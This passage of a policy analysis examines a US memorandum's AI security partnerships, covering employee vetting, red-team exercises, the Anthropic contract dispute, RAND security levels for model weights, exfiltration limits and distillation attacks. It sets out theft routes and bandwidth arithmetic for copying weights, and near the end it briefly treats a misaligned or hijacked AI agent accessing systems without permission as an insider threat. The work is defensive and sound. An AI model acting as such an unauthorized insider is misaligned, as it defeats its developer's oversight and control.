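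The act is also poorly suited to AI, even when it is in force. Congress wrote it before generative AI, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in November that experts see uncertainty over liability as a main reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need, but he would add distillation attacks to them. That addition makes sense because the act's definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only violates a consumer's terms of service, and a rival laboratory that pays for its accounts and asks ordinary questions could argue that this exclusion covers it.

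The act's protection against lawsuits also generally depends on the company reporting to the government through the Department of Homeland Security. A developer that reports directly to the NSA may not get that protection, though it keeps some of the act's others. Section 4(c) gives Homeland Security no role, so whoever drafts the agreements will have to either route reports through a department that is not a party to them or leave companies with more of the legal risk.

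### Vetting employees

Help with vetting could be the most valuable service on the list, and it is legally the most difficult. An employer's background check and a government security clearance are both meant to establish whether a person can be trusted, but they use very different information.

An employer usually hires an outside firm to confirm an applicant's identity, degrees and past jobs and to search criminal records. The firm has no access to intelligence files. For a security clearance, the applicant fills in a long questionnaire about foreign relatives and contacts, travel, debts and drug use. Investigators check the answers against government records and interview people who know the applicant. An agency then decides whether to grant the clearance and keeps monitoring the person afterward.

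The government can't simply give a security clearance to everyone who works on a frontier model. Clearances are for people who need classified information, and a commercial model's weights are not classified. Clearances are also limited to US citizens, with rare exceptions, and a large share of the researchers at American AI companies come from abroad, many of them from China.

Employment law restricts what a company can do by itself:

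- The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires an applicant's written permission before an outside firm runs a check. The employer must also show the applicant the report before rejecting them because of it.
- Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by national origin, so a company can't refuse to hire people because they were born in China.
- The Immigration and Nationality Act prohibits most employers from preferring citizens over refugees and many permanent residents, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. People on temporary work visas do not have this protection, but Title VII still covers them.
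- The Employee Polygraph Protection Act keeps most private employers from using lie detectors, which the NSA uses on its own staff.

Title VII has a national security exception that lets an employer turn away someone who fails a security requirement that a statute or executive order imposes on the job. Section 4(c) imposes no requirement on any job at a private company, so a developer that rejected an engineer after a government warning probably could not rely on the exception. A contract for classified work could supply such a requirement, but only for the people doing that work.

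Within these limits, agencies could still teach a company's security staff how foreign services recruit engineers, and sponsor clearances for a few of those staff so that they can hear about specific cases. With an employee's written consent, an agency might also check the employee's name against its records and report back to the company. Consent matters because the Privacy Act limits what agencies can disclose about citizens and permanent residents.

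In exchange, the company would have to give an intelligence agency a list of the people with access to its most valuable files. That list would also be worth stealing, because a foreign service could use it to choose whom to bribe or threaten.

A name check can mislead a developer whether it flags an engineer or clears one. If an agency says an engineer is a risk but won't say why, the developer can't question the evidence, and it can't show the evidence to a court if it fires the engineer and is sued. The agency may also be mistaken. In January 2022 federal prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an MIT engineer they had accused of concealing ties to China, because they could no longer prove it. An engineer with no record may pass the check and take a bribe the next year.

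The case of Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google, shows why screening employees only when they are hired is not enough. Google hired him in 2019, and in 2022 he began copying thousands of pages about the chips and software in its AI data centers. He pasted the text into a notes application on his work laptop, converted it to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Meanwhile, he was setting up his own AI company in China. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft.

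Better monitoring of file transfers might have caught Ding without government help. But Google learned about his Chinese company only after he had presented it to investors in Beijing, and an agency that follows the Chinese AI industry might have noticed sooner. A partnership could help most here, provided that someone at the agency can recognize that a founder in Beijing is also an employee in California, and is allowed to tell the employer.

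Some insiders steal secrets for commercial gain rather than for a foreign government. Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer on Google's self-driving cars, downloaded thousands of files before he left in 2016 to found a company that Uber soon bought. He pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft in 2020, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of the sentence. An intelligence agency would have had little information to offer about Levandowski, and a company that concentrated on its Chinese employees would have missed him.

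A developer would do better to vet people by what they can access than by their nationality. Everyone who can copy the weights could go through the same checks and monitoring. This is easier to defend in court, and it costs less as the company reduces the number of people with that access.

### Red-team exercises

The "joint AI red-team exercises" that Section 4(c) offers could involve attacking the model, for instance by trying to trick it into helping with a cyberattack, or attacking the company by trying to reach the model's weights. Only the second kind directly tests whether a thief could steal the weights, but officials could count either as a partnership activity.

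The government's advantage is its knowledge of how foreign intelligence services operate. Commercial testers can imitate known criminal groups well, but the NSA has tracked state hackers for years and breaks into foreign networks itself. Its staff can therefore better judge what a capable state would try against a company that has already fixed its obvious security weaknesses.

An exercise would start with written permission, since breaking into a computer without it is a crime. The company and the testers agree on what is off limits, such as a training run that would cost millions of dollars to restart. The testers might then begin with the access of an ordinary employee and see how close they can get to the weights. Afterward they explain each step to the company's defenders, who fix the weaknesses before the testers try again.

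The NSA already offers defense companies automated penetration tests. Its AI-powered service can simulate an attack by an outsider or a malicious insider, with or without a password, and it repeats the attack after a repair to confirm that the repair worked. But the NSA designed the service for small businesses with no expertise in such tests. A frontier AI developer would need people who can spend weeks testing one network, and the government has few of them to lend.

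The company reveals more during this testing than in any other part of a partnership. The final report lists ways to steal its model, some of which will still work for a while. If the agency keeps a copy, the company depends on the agency's security as well as its own. Companies may also worry that if the testers find a flaw in software that foreign governments also use, the NSA might prefer to keep it secret for its own spying. A sensible agreement would settle beforehand who keeps the report, for how long, and who tells the software's maker about any flaws.

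### Joint research

A company might need the government's help with security research because some of the work depends on secret knowledge or unusual facilities. Cost is unlikely to be the main reason, since the largest developers can outspend many government research programs.

The NSA, for example, has studied for decades how electronic equipment leaks information through its electromagnetic emissions. A developer could ask whether someone outside a data center could learn anything useful from the emissions of its racks of AI chips. The developer would supply the chips and explain how it runs them, and government scientists would supply the instruments and their knowledge of foreign techniques.

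The Department of Energy's laboratories have a standard contract for joint research with companies, the cooperative research and development agreement. A laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but it can't pay the company. The parties decide in advance who will own any inventions, and they can keep the results confidential for up to five years.

Secrecy is the most likely cause of failure. If the results draw on classified methods, the government may classify them, and the company's uncleared engineers could not read the findings about their own equipment. A project can avoid this by keeping the secret explanation of a weakness separate from unclassified instructions for fixing it. A three-year study could also end with advice about machines that nobody still uses, because a developer may replace its chips and software within two years.

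### Technical support

The NSA's routine services for defense companies are the part of Section 4(c) that agencies could deliver soonest. The simplest is Protective DNS, which checks each web address a computer looks up against a list of addresses that hackers are known to use and blocks any match. An employee who clicks on a link to a listed address in a fraudulent email gets an error message instead of malicious software. The NSA adds addresses from its own intelligence to the list. According to the NSA official quoted by MeriTalk, the agency has blocked 70 million malicious activities, though most were presumably routine and the total doesn't show how many would have succeeded.

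A second service, attack surface management, scans everything a company has exposed to the internet and sends back a ranked list of problems. It often finds systems the company has forgotten, such as an old test server that still accepts a default password. The Pentagon program offers similar scans and, for companies that want it, deeper analysis of network records.

To use these services, a company only has to reveal which addresses its computers look up and which of its machines face the internet, and commercial providers handle some of the setup. The help is basic. The NSA built much of it for small suppliers, some of which have no security staff, so a company like Google would gain little from a free web filter.

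A frontier developer's suppliers, such as a firm that labels training data or maintains a data center's cooling, may have weak defenses and a working password for a larger company's network. Such a firm qualifies for the NSA's services only if it has military work of its own or access to the department's non-public information. Extending the services to these suppliers would be cheap and would probably improve security more than giving them to the developers.

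Free services can also create false confidence. A web filter stops careless attacks and some careful ones, but it can't stop an engineer from carrying model weights out on a hard drive. If officials measure success by the number of companies enrolled, they could report progress while the weights remain easy to steal.

### The Anthropic dispute and the threat to end contracts

The partnerships depend on companies being willing to take part, and the Department of War, which co-leads them, spent the months before NSPM-11 in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, one of the leading developers. Anthropic's Claude was the first commercial large language model authorized for classified networks, according to Breaking Defense. Anthropic's contract prohibited using the model for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted the model for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic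 refused to drop the limits. Tension had also grown in February 2026, when the company questioned the reported use of Claude in planning operations against Venezuela and Iran.

Trump then ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label officials normally use for foreign threats, as MeriTalk noted. Anthropic filed two lawsuits alleging illegal retaliation, and both were under way when Trump signed the memorandum. Meanwhile, the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model.

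Section 3(b) of NSPM-11 sets a general rule for conflicts like that one. Agency heads must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" against the policies in Section 2. The rule also covers subcontractors. An agency can end a contract "for default" if the supplier failed to do what it promised, and the supplier may then owe money. It can also end one "for convenience" without any fault by the supplier, but then it normally pays for the work already done.

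The directive does not define a pattern, and Section 2 is broad. The policy most relevant to Anthropic's case bars suppliers from disabling a system the military depends on. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that the administration would have to carry out the policy contract by contract, and that she was waiting to see the wording of an actual clause.

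Declining a security partnership should not count as a violation, because Section 2 requires agencies, not companies, to maintain close partnerships. A company that turned down a red-team exercise but delivered everything in its contract would have a strong case that it had met its obligations.

Agency heads can also grant waivers of up to one year when they need a company despite its conduct. They must report each waiver in writing to the president's science and national security advisers within 30 days. The White House text gives "threat intelligence sharing" as one example of an acceptable reason, so a company otherwise shut out of government business could remain a security partner.

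Without a waiver, a developer that loses its military contracts under Section 3(b) could also lose government warnings about foreign hackers, even though its models would be just as valuable to thieves as before. The existing programs for defense companies require a contract. Under the Pentagon's rules, a company that stops being a defense contractor must return or destroy the threat information it has received if the government tells it to. A new program that admits companies without contracts could also prevent this loss. An unpaid partnership under Section 4(c) might not need a waiver, because Section 3(b) ends contracts and the partnership clause does not require a company to have any.

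This pressure could well discourage cooperation. A developer that opens its network to the Department of War reveals its weaknesses to a customer that may later want to punish it. A one-year waiver also gives officials a regular opportunity to ask for concessions. Crowell & Moring asks whether joining another voluntary part of NSPM-11, a reserve of outside AI experts, could become an unspoken condition of doing business with the military and intelligence agencies. The same could happen with security partnerships. Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, says the memorandum's central credibility problem is the gap between what it says and how people believe the administration will apply it. He also asks what the country gains by losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

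Companies arguably have strong reasons to cooperate anyway. Nguyen, in the essay paired with Horowitz's, describes the government's approach as a mix of incentives and penalties that combines large contracts with shared threat intelligence and joint work against distillation. Developers also want to protect their models because a theft could wipe out their investment. Eight companies signed agreements for classified work in May, well after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

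Anthropic's own behavior partly supports the reply. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic was among the companies that told the NSA this year about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration then asked the companies to pause that work, so being candid had a downside for them even when relations were good enough for a private conversation.

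The threat of losing contracts will therefore probably affect how much the leading developers reveal, but it is unlikely to keep them away altogether. Most will accept a briefing about foreign hackers, because they give up almost nothing by receiving one. Handing over a list of employees, or giving government testers access to the network where the weights are stored, requires trust that the information won't be used in a contract dispute. The Pentagon's existing rules offer some reassurance about bidding for new contracts, but they do not expressly stop officials from using what they learn when deciding whether to end an existing one. Agencies could promise not to do so in their agreements with AI companies, which would require no new law and very little sacrifice on their part.

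## Protecting model weights from theft

Stolen model weights are easier to use than stolen jet engine plans, which still require special alloys, machine tools and people who have built engines before. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the nonprofit research organization RAND, lists only two further requirements for using stolen weights: computing power to run the model, and its architecture, meaning the arrangement of the network that the weights fit into. The report put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), a tiny fraction of what training costs.

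Computing power limits what a thief can do with stolen weights. A few servers can run one copy of the model, which may be enough for a team of hackers. Serving a whole country, or running a hundred thousand copies as automated researchers, takes huge numbers of chips, and US export controls make the best ones hard to get in China. Lack of know-how is a weaker limit. RAND thinks a thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves, and an established laboratory could probably write the remaining software, though a criminal gang might fail.

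Stolen weights also lose value over time. Developers replace their models within months, so weights that took two years to steal may be little better than a model anyone can download. This loss of value matters less if the model can do AI research. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest level of protection, is designed for a laboratory close to automating its own research. A rival with a copy of that laboratory's best model, and enough chips, could use it to build the next one. The models that most need protection may therefore be unreleased ones.

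### The five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at AI companies, and listed 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights. Attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real targets. The methods range from guessing passwords to bribing employees and planting devices. Some are cheap; for example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

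RAND sorted attackers into five grades and defined a security level for each. A system at a given level can probably stop the matching grade of attacker, and each level includes the defenses of those below it. In the table, the level 5 defenses come from Thiergart and colleagues, and the rest come from RAND.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of added defenses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
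| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access only through restricted software, an insider threat program, tests by an elite outside team |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use |
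| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No connection to outside networks, shielded rooms, tamper-resistant chips |

The same intelligence service can go from a level 4 to a level 5 attacker if it gives the target higher priority. RAND estimates that the top states can each run more than 100 level 4 operations a year. For level 5, Thiergart and colleagues assume the equivalent of 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. A developer can't see how high a priority it is for a foreign government, but that priority probably rises with each better model.

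RAND says its lists of defenses are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. The experts it consulted agreed much more about what criminals can do than about what states can do, so a claim to have reached level 4 or 5 is less well supported than a claim to have reached level 2.

Serious work on level 5 began in 2025. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, called for a national effort to reach it in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published by the think tank IFP. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues came from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project founded in March 2025. Its participants include AI company decision-makers, chip suppliers and data center operators, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. By 2028 or 2029, the group wants laboratories to be able to put level 5 in place within six months of deciding to. Its March 2026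 draft covers only the measures that take years to prepare. Security officials from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but this does not mean that their companies have adopted it.

### What developers have promised

The leading developers tie security to how dangerous a model could be, so the promised protection should rise as models improve. Their 2025 policies set quite different goals:

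- Anthropic put its "ASL-3" security standard into effect in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The standard aims to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders, but excludes sophisticated insiders and the most capable states. That is close to RAND's level 3, with a weaker promise on insiders.
- Google DeepMind used RAND's scale directly in its September 2025 framework. It recommended level 2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, level 3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate it. These are recommendations for the industry and do not reveal which level Google has reached.
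- OpenAI's April 2025 framework required stronger security controls for models with "High" dangerous capabilities. It did not use RAND's levels.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate the measures it would take alone from stricter ones it thinks the whole industry should take. A company that locks down its research alone may lose ground to one that does not, and the change fits this wider problem.

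Each company decides whether it has met its own standard, and outsiders can only estimate its security level. The speaker in *Security*, a May 2025 talk published by the research group FAR.AI, noted that no laboratory's level was public and offered only a personal estimate. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, puts the frontier companies at roughly level 3. If that is right, they can resist criminals but not a determined foreign state.

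Even level 3 may be too high a rating. According to the same article, an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day of its limited release. The group apparently used the model without copying its weights, but RAND's level 3 requires suppliers to be as secure as the developer, and the group got in through a supplier.

### Finding the copies and reducing access

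To protect a model's weights, a company has to keep track of every copy. During training, the developer's computers regularly save the weights so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. Researchers make more copies to test or adjust the model, and every data center that serves customers also needs one. According to the FAR.AI talk, some weights were still on researchers' own laptops in 2025.

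A developer first needs an inventory of every copy of its model weights. It moves the copies it needs onto a small number of monitored servers, deletes the rest, and scans its network for large files that could be weights. RAND treats this as a prerequisite for many other defenses. The work is ongoing and has to cover copies saved during training, because one saved near the end may be almost as good as the finished model, and a thief needs only the least protected copy.

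The next step is to reduce the number of people who can read the files. Most employees need to use a model but don't need to see its weights. An engineer who wants to run 1,000 test questions can submit them to a program that returns the answers and offers no command for copying the weights. RAND requires such a restricted interface from level 3 up.

Thiergart and colleagues propose stricter controls. Only code that the company has tested and digitally signed may run beside the weights, and engineers can't type commands there directly. Two authorized people must approve each sensitive operation, so a spy would need to recruit both or deceive one. Administrators of the permission system could grant themselves access to the weights, so they need the same vetting as the few people who still have it, even if they never work on AI.

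### Limiting outgoing data

Model weights are far larger than almost anything else a developer has to send out of a secure network, so a limit on outgoing data can hinder their theft while still allowing most legitimate transfers.

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, for a total of 8 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) a second, copying the whole file out would take about 13 minutes. A thief could finish before anyone read the first alarm. If a device on the only network route out limits traffic to 10 megabits (10 million bits) a second, the same theft would take about 9 days.

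The nine-day delay helps only if someone is monitoring the traffic. A thief could avoid attention by using 1 percent of the permitted traffic, but the theft would then take about two and a half years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete. The thief could also halve the time by compressing each parameter to half a byte, though this would make the model somewhat worse. Thiergart and colleagues want the traffic limit built into hardware, so that a hacker who takes over the software can't raise it.

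The method works much better for a model that only the company's own researchers use. A token of English text takes up very roughly 32 bits, so a 10-megabit connection can carry about 300,000 tokens a second, enough for some 6,000 people receiving 50 tokens a second each. Serving a million people at once at that rate would take 1.6 gigabits a second, and a thief with that much bandwidth could copy out the weights in less than an hour and a half.

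Dividing the service among many sites would lower the limit at each one, but a thief who broke into several could take a different part of the weights from each. Developers can also save capacity by sending only the final answer and keeping the model's intermediate reasoning inside. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the defense fails if a model's necessary output is not much smaller than its weights.

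A limit on the network does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a storage device. Eight trillion bits is one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive smaller than a phone, so the developer also has to control what people carry in and out.

### Encrypting weights while in use

Companies routinely encrypt files on disks and as they move between machines. But a chip ordinarily has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them, and at that moment anyone who controls the machine can copy them from its memory.

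Confidential computing tries to protect model weights while they are in use. The AI chip first uses a secret key built in by its manufacturer to prove that it is genuine and running approved software. The developer's system then releases the decryption key to that chip alone. The chip decrypts the weights in memory that the rest of the machine can't read, does its calculations, and encrypts whatever it sends out. This is particularly useful to a developer that rents its computers, because the cloud company's administrators can run the machines but can't read the weights.

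Chips on the market in early 2026 did not fully provide this, according to Thiergart and colleagues. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the machine's main processor for part of the protection, and commercial products are not guaranteed to withstand physical attacks on the hardware. A hacker might also leak the weights by running approved operations in an unintended order. To prevent this, the chip could check the order of operations, or the developer could merge small operations into larger blocks and verify each block. The draft lists the feasibility of both defenses as an open question.

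### Isolating the network

In the level 5 draft, the developer keeps its weights in "weight enclaves", small isolated networks that each occupy a single building. The enclaves sit inside a larger company network with no connection to the internet. Researchers work in the outer network and send approved requests to the enclaves. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one device does not expose the data. Any transfer out of an enclave that exceeds the data limit must travel on an encrypted drive.

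That last rule could be very expensive. Developers increasingly spread one training run over several data centers, which must constantly exchange large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues concede that their rules may make such training infeasible, and tentatively suggest exchanging drives once a day instead. They have asked for evidence on whether long-distance links can be made safe enough to relax the rule.

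Isolation also conflicts with selling the model, since customers can't reach a network that has no outside connections. A developer could keep its newest model isolated while selling an older one, but once it sells the newest, the copy that serves customers needs an outside connection and is no longer isolated.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a partial solution, a data center that only runs finished models and has fixed software and links that can physically carry data in only one direction. RAND concludes that builders could start now with proven technology. It recommends such centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects because limits on connections, updates and physical access make them unsuitable for general use.

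### Securing the hardware supply

Someone who alters a chip during manufacture can add a backdoor that bypasses every defense described so far. A buyer can check where parts came from, x-ray a few and test whether a sample of chips rejects unsigned software. These checks catch counterfeits and crude changes but are less likely to find a small, deliberate flaw among billions of transistors.

Thiergart and colleagues advise developers to use several suppliers where possible, but very few companies make chips good enough for frontier AI. The advice to negotiate early is more practical, because chip companies have to include security features before they complete a design, and the work takes years. A developer that wants tamper-resistant chips in 2029 needs to ask for them before 2028.

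### What the government can add

Of the services in Section 4(c), the NSA's routine technical support mostly helps with levels 1 and 2 of this scale, which a leading developer should have passed long ago. Level 3 requires elite testers, whom a company can hire itself. Government testers and threat intelligence help most at levels 4 and 5, where the attackers are foreign states.

Thiergart and colleagues identify several parts of level 5 where a company's own money may not be enough:

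- **Vetting.** Their draft includes a private version of the questionnaire for security clearances, but they call private vetting inherently limited. Section 4(c) offers help with this.
- **Encryption devices.** The NSA certifies a class of network encryptors above the commercial standard, and only the government and its contractors can get them. Section 4(c) does not mention them.
- **Chip manufacture.** The Pentagon's Trusted Foundry program, which uses manufacturers the government has approved, could supply some components. It too is closed to companies that are not working for the government, and Section 4(c) does not mention it.
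- **Inspection of secure rooms.** The government accredits the rooms in which people handle secret intelligence. The draft would let a company's own security chief certify the equivalent rooms for AI, and its authors ask whether that gives enough assurance. Help with data center security under Section 4(c) could include an independent inspection.

Officials could interpret "technical support" broadly enough to include encryptors, and a developer with a suitable military contract may be able to get them anyway. The larger gap is that the White House text sets no security level for anyone to meet, so a partnership could continue for years without anyone testing whether the weights are protected against a serious attack.

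An easy improvement would be for every agreement to state the company's current security level, its target and a date for an outside test. This requires no new law, but it does require the company's consent, which a developer far from its target has an obvious reason to withhold.

### Requiring a level by law

Only Congress could make a security level compulsory across the industry. The basic argument for doing so is that a developer does not bear all the harm from a theft. It loses revenue and part of its lead, but other people suffer if a hostile government uses the model to attack hospitals or power companies. The developer therefore has reason to spend less on security than the public would want. A common rule would also stop American companies from gaining on one another by skimping on security, though it would not slow their foreign rivals.

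Long construction times strengthen the case for passing a law before the first major theft, because developers may need new buildings and redesigned chips that would take years to complete.

A separate RAND report examined how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce security standards. It found four foundations for compliance: a capable institution in charge, clear requirements, checks on compliance, and enforcement. Section 4(c) names officials to lead the work, which at best provides the first of these.

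The nuclear example also shows how unusual a level 5 requirement would be. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires power plants to defend against a specified kind of attacker and stages mock assaults at least every three years. But its rules excuse plant owners from defending against an enemy government, because that is the military's job. A level 5 law would require AI companies to defend against enemy governments. Congress could hardly impose that duty fairly without also guaranteeing government help.

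Cost is the easiest objection to answer. Guards, shielded rooms and special chips are expensive, but a rule could apply only to the most capable models with unpublished weights, whose developers already spend billions.

Slower research is a harder problem. Engineers would wait for approval of code they now run immediately, and might lose the ability to train across several sites. Suppose strict security slowed a developer by three months a year, and a theft would wipe out a 12-month lead. If the chance of a theft were 10 percent a year, the developer would give up three months to save 1.2 months on average. At 50 percent, it would save six months, more than it gave up. This calculation ignores the harm a thief could do with the model. Whether strict security is worth the delay depends heavily on the likelihood of theft, which nobody outside the intelligence agencies can estimate well.

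Companies may also fear how inspectors would use their findings, a concern the Anthropic dispute may already have raised about voluntary partnerships. The NSA's role could add to this fear. VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. A developer might reasonably suspect that an agency inspecting its security would also take an interest in its research. Congress could reduce these concerns by assigning inspections to a civilian regulator or licensed private firms, and by limiting what they share with other agencies.

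Companies might also satisfy the checklist and neglect everything else, a risk RAND warns of in prescriptive frameworks generally. Realistic attack tests partly address this, since a tester who reaches the weights shows that the defenses are inadequate even if the company has met every requirement on the checklist.

On balance, the case is strong for requiring level 3 now, with outside verification. The developers are supposedly near it already, so the main new work would be proving it. Requiring level 4 makes sense for the most capable models after a few years' notice. Level 5 is poorly suited to an immediate legal requirement because its standard is still a first draft with major questions open. One of the bills before Congress could instead require early preparations for level 5, such as ordering suitable chips and choosing sites that can be shielded later.

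### Research secrets and AI insiders

A developer can protect its weights well and still lose its most dangerous secret, which may be something its researchers found while testing a model. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics to withstand quantum computers. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

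The NSA had called for an immediate switch to the new encryption three days earlier. It warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). VandeHei reports that intelligence officials also feared that China could steal the companies' work.

A limit on outgoing data would not keep a mathematical attack on encryption secret. A 20-page description of the attack contains about half a million bits and would pass through the 10-megabit-per-second connection in a twentieth of a second. An employee could also remember the main idea. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which covers the research knowledge behind AI models, finds that such secrets are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can reveal some of them. It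 proposes five separate security levels for them. The same reasoning applies to knowledge of a flaw in encryption.

Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and tightened security around their most capable models. The tighter security matters because anyone who stole one of those models might be able to repeat the discovery. The companies also plan to move their own systems to the new encryption by the first half of 2027. As others do the same, the findings will become less valuable, though they could still expose old messages that someone has already collected.

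Nobody can work out Claude's weights by reasoning alone, but anyone good enough at mathematics can find a mathematical flaw. Even perfect secrecy might therefore not keep such a flaw hidden for long, and two companies have already found such weaknesses independently. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

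The government is nevertheless considering tighter control. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that the NSA may require security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography and limit how commercial users can use AI for it. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, cites a Reuters story that the agency may also demand a first look at findings. Constantin adds that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused the work, though VandeHei wrote a day earlier that it was unclear whether all three had. Clearances generally go only to citizens, so requiring them could exclude some of the people best able to understand the problem.

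Section 4(c) would be an awkward basis for helping companies protect the details of an encryption flaw that an AI helped find. It covers helping willing companies secure "AI technologies", and such a flaw is not obviously an AI technology. Agencies could still offer the companies threat warnings and help vetting the few researchers who know the details.

A company's own AI agents can also access systems without permission. Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned or hijacked model as an insider threat that many of the same defenses would hinder, but Section 4(c) does not require agencies to address this threat.

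## Detecting and stopping distillation attacks

Even perfect protection of the weights does not stop distillation, because the rival needs only the answers that the developer sells to its customers.

### How a model learns from another model's answers

Suppose a laboratory wants its model (the "student"), which it has already trained on ordinary text, to get better at fixing software bugs. It collects a few hundred thousand pieces of faulty code, sends each one to a stronger model (the "teacher") and saves the answers. It discards the bad answers, which is fairly easy for code because a computer can run each fix to check whether it works. The laboratory then trains the student to predict the remaining answers one token at a time, adjusting its weights to make the teacher's wording more likely. With enough examples, the student learns to fix bugs that the laboratory never sent to the teacher.

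The teacher can also write out its reasoning, which shows the student a method as well as an answer. Or it can grade the student's own attempts, so that the student learns by trial and error to earn better grades. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese company DeepSeek of using Claude in both ways.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for a November investigation, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one of the papers, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train a model from Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because the output of one expensive query can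 be used repeatedly.

Licensed distillation uses the same technique as a distillation attack. Google distills its large Gemini models into the cheaper Gemini Flash, and academics often distill commercial models for research, as Helen Toner told senators in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner, a former OpenAI board member, heads a policy research center at Georgetown University. Developers generally tolerate academic distillation that isn't used to build a competitor. OpenAI's terms restrict customers from using its models' answers to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic requires permission.

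The difference is therefore in who is asking and why, and neither is clear from a single request. One prompt that Anthropic gives as typical of these campaigns asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Any business might send that prompt, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

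### What developers and the government have reported

OpenAI told a House committee in February 2026 that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through outside routing services that hid their origin. OpenAI's efforts to block distillation had not ended the problem, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Anthropic published figures for three Chinese companies the same month. It added Alibaba in a June 10 letter to two senators, which Freifeld (2026) describes in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

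| Company Anthropic accused | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax together |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | (same total) |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | (same total) |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |

The White House made its own accusation on April 23. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in a memo to agency heads that foreign groups, mainly in China, were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to extract capabilities from American models, as ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* reports. Anthropic had published a similar number two months earlier, so outsiders can't tell how much the government relied on separate evidence.

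The NSA, the FBI and CISA gave much more detail in a joint advisory on September 8. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies also listed the models each company had used. They accused Moonshot of distilling 18 American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*.

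The agencies were more careful about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

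Chinese developers almost certainly train on the answers of American models, since some of their researchers have published papers about doing it. The size of these distillation campaigns is less certain, because the counts come from companies that have a commercial interest in the dispute, and only those companies hold the full records. Anthropic, for example, cites distillation as a reason for stricter export controls on chips.

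### Why limits on single accounts fail

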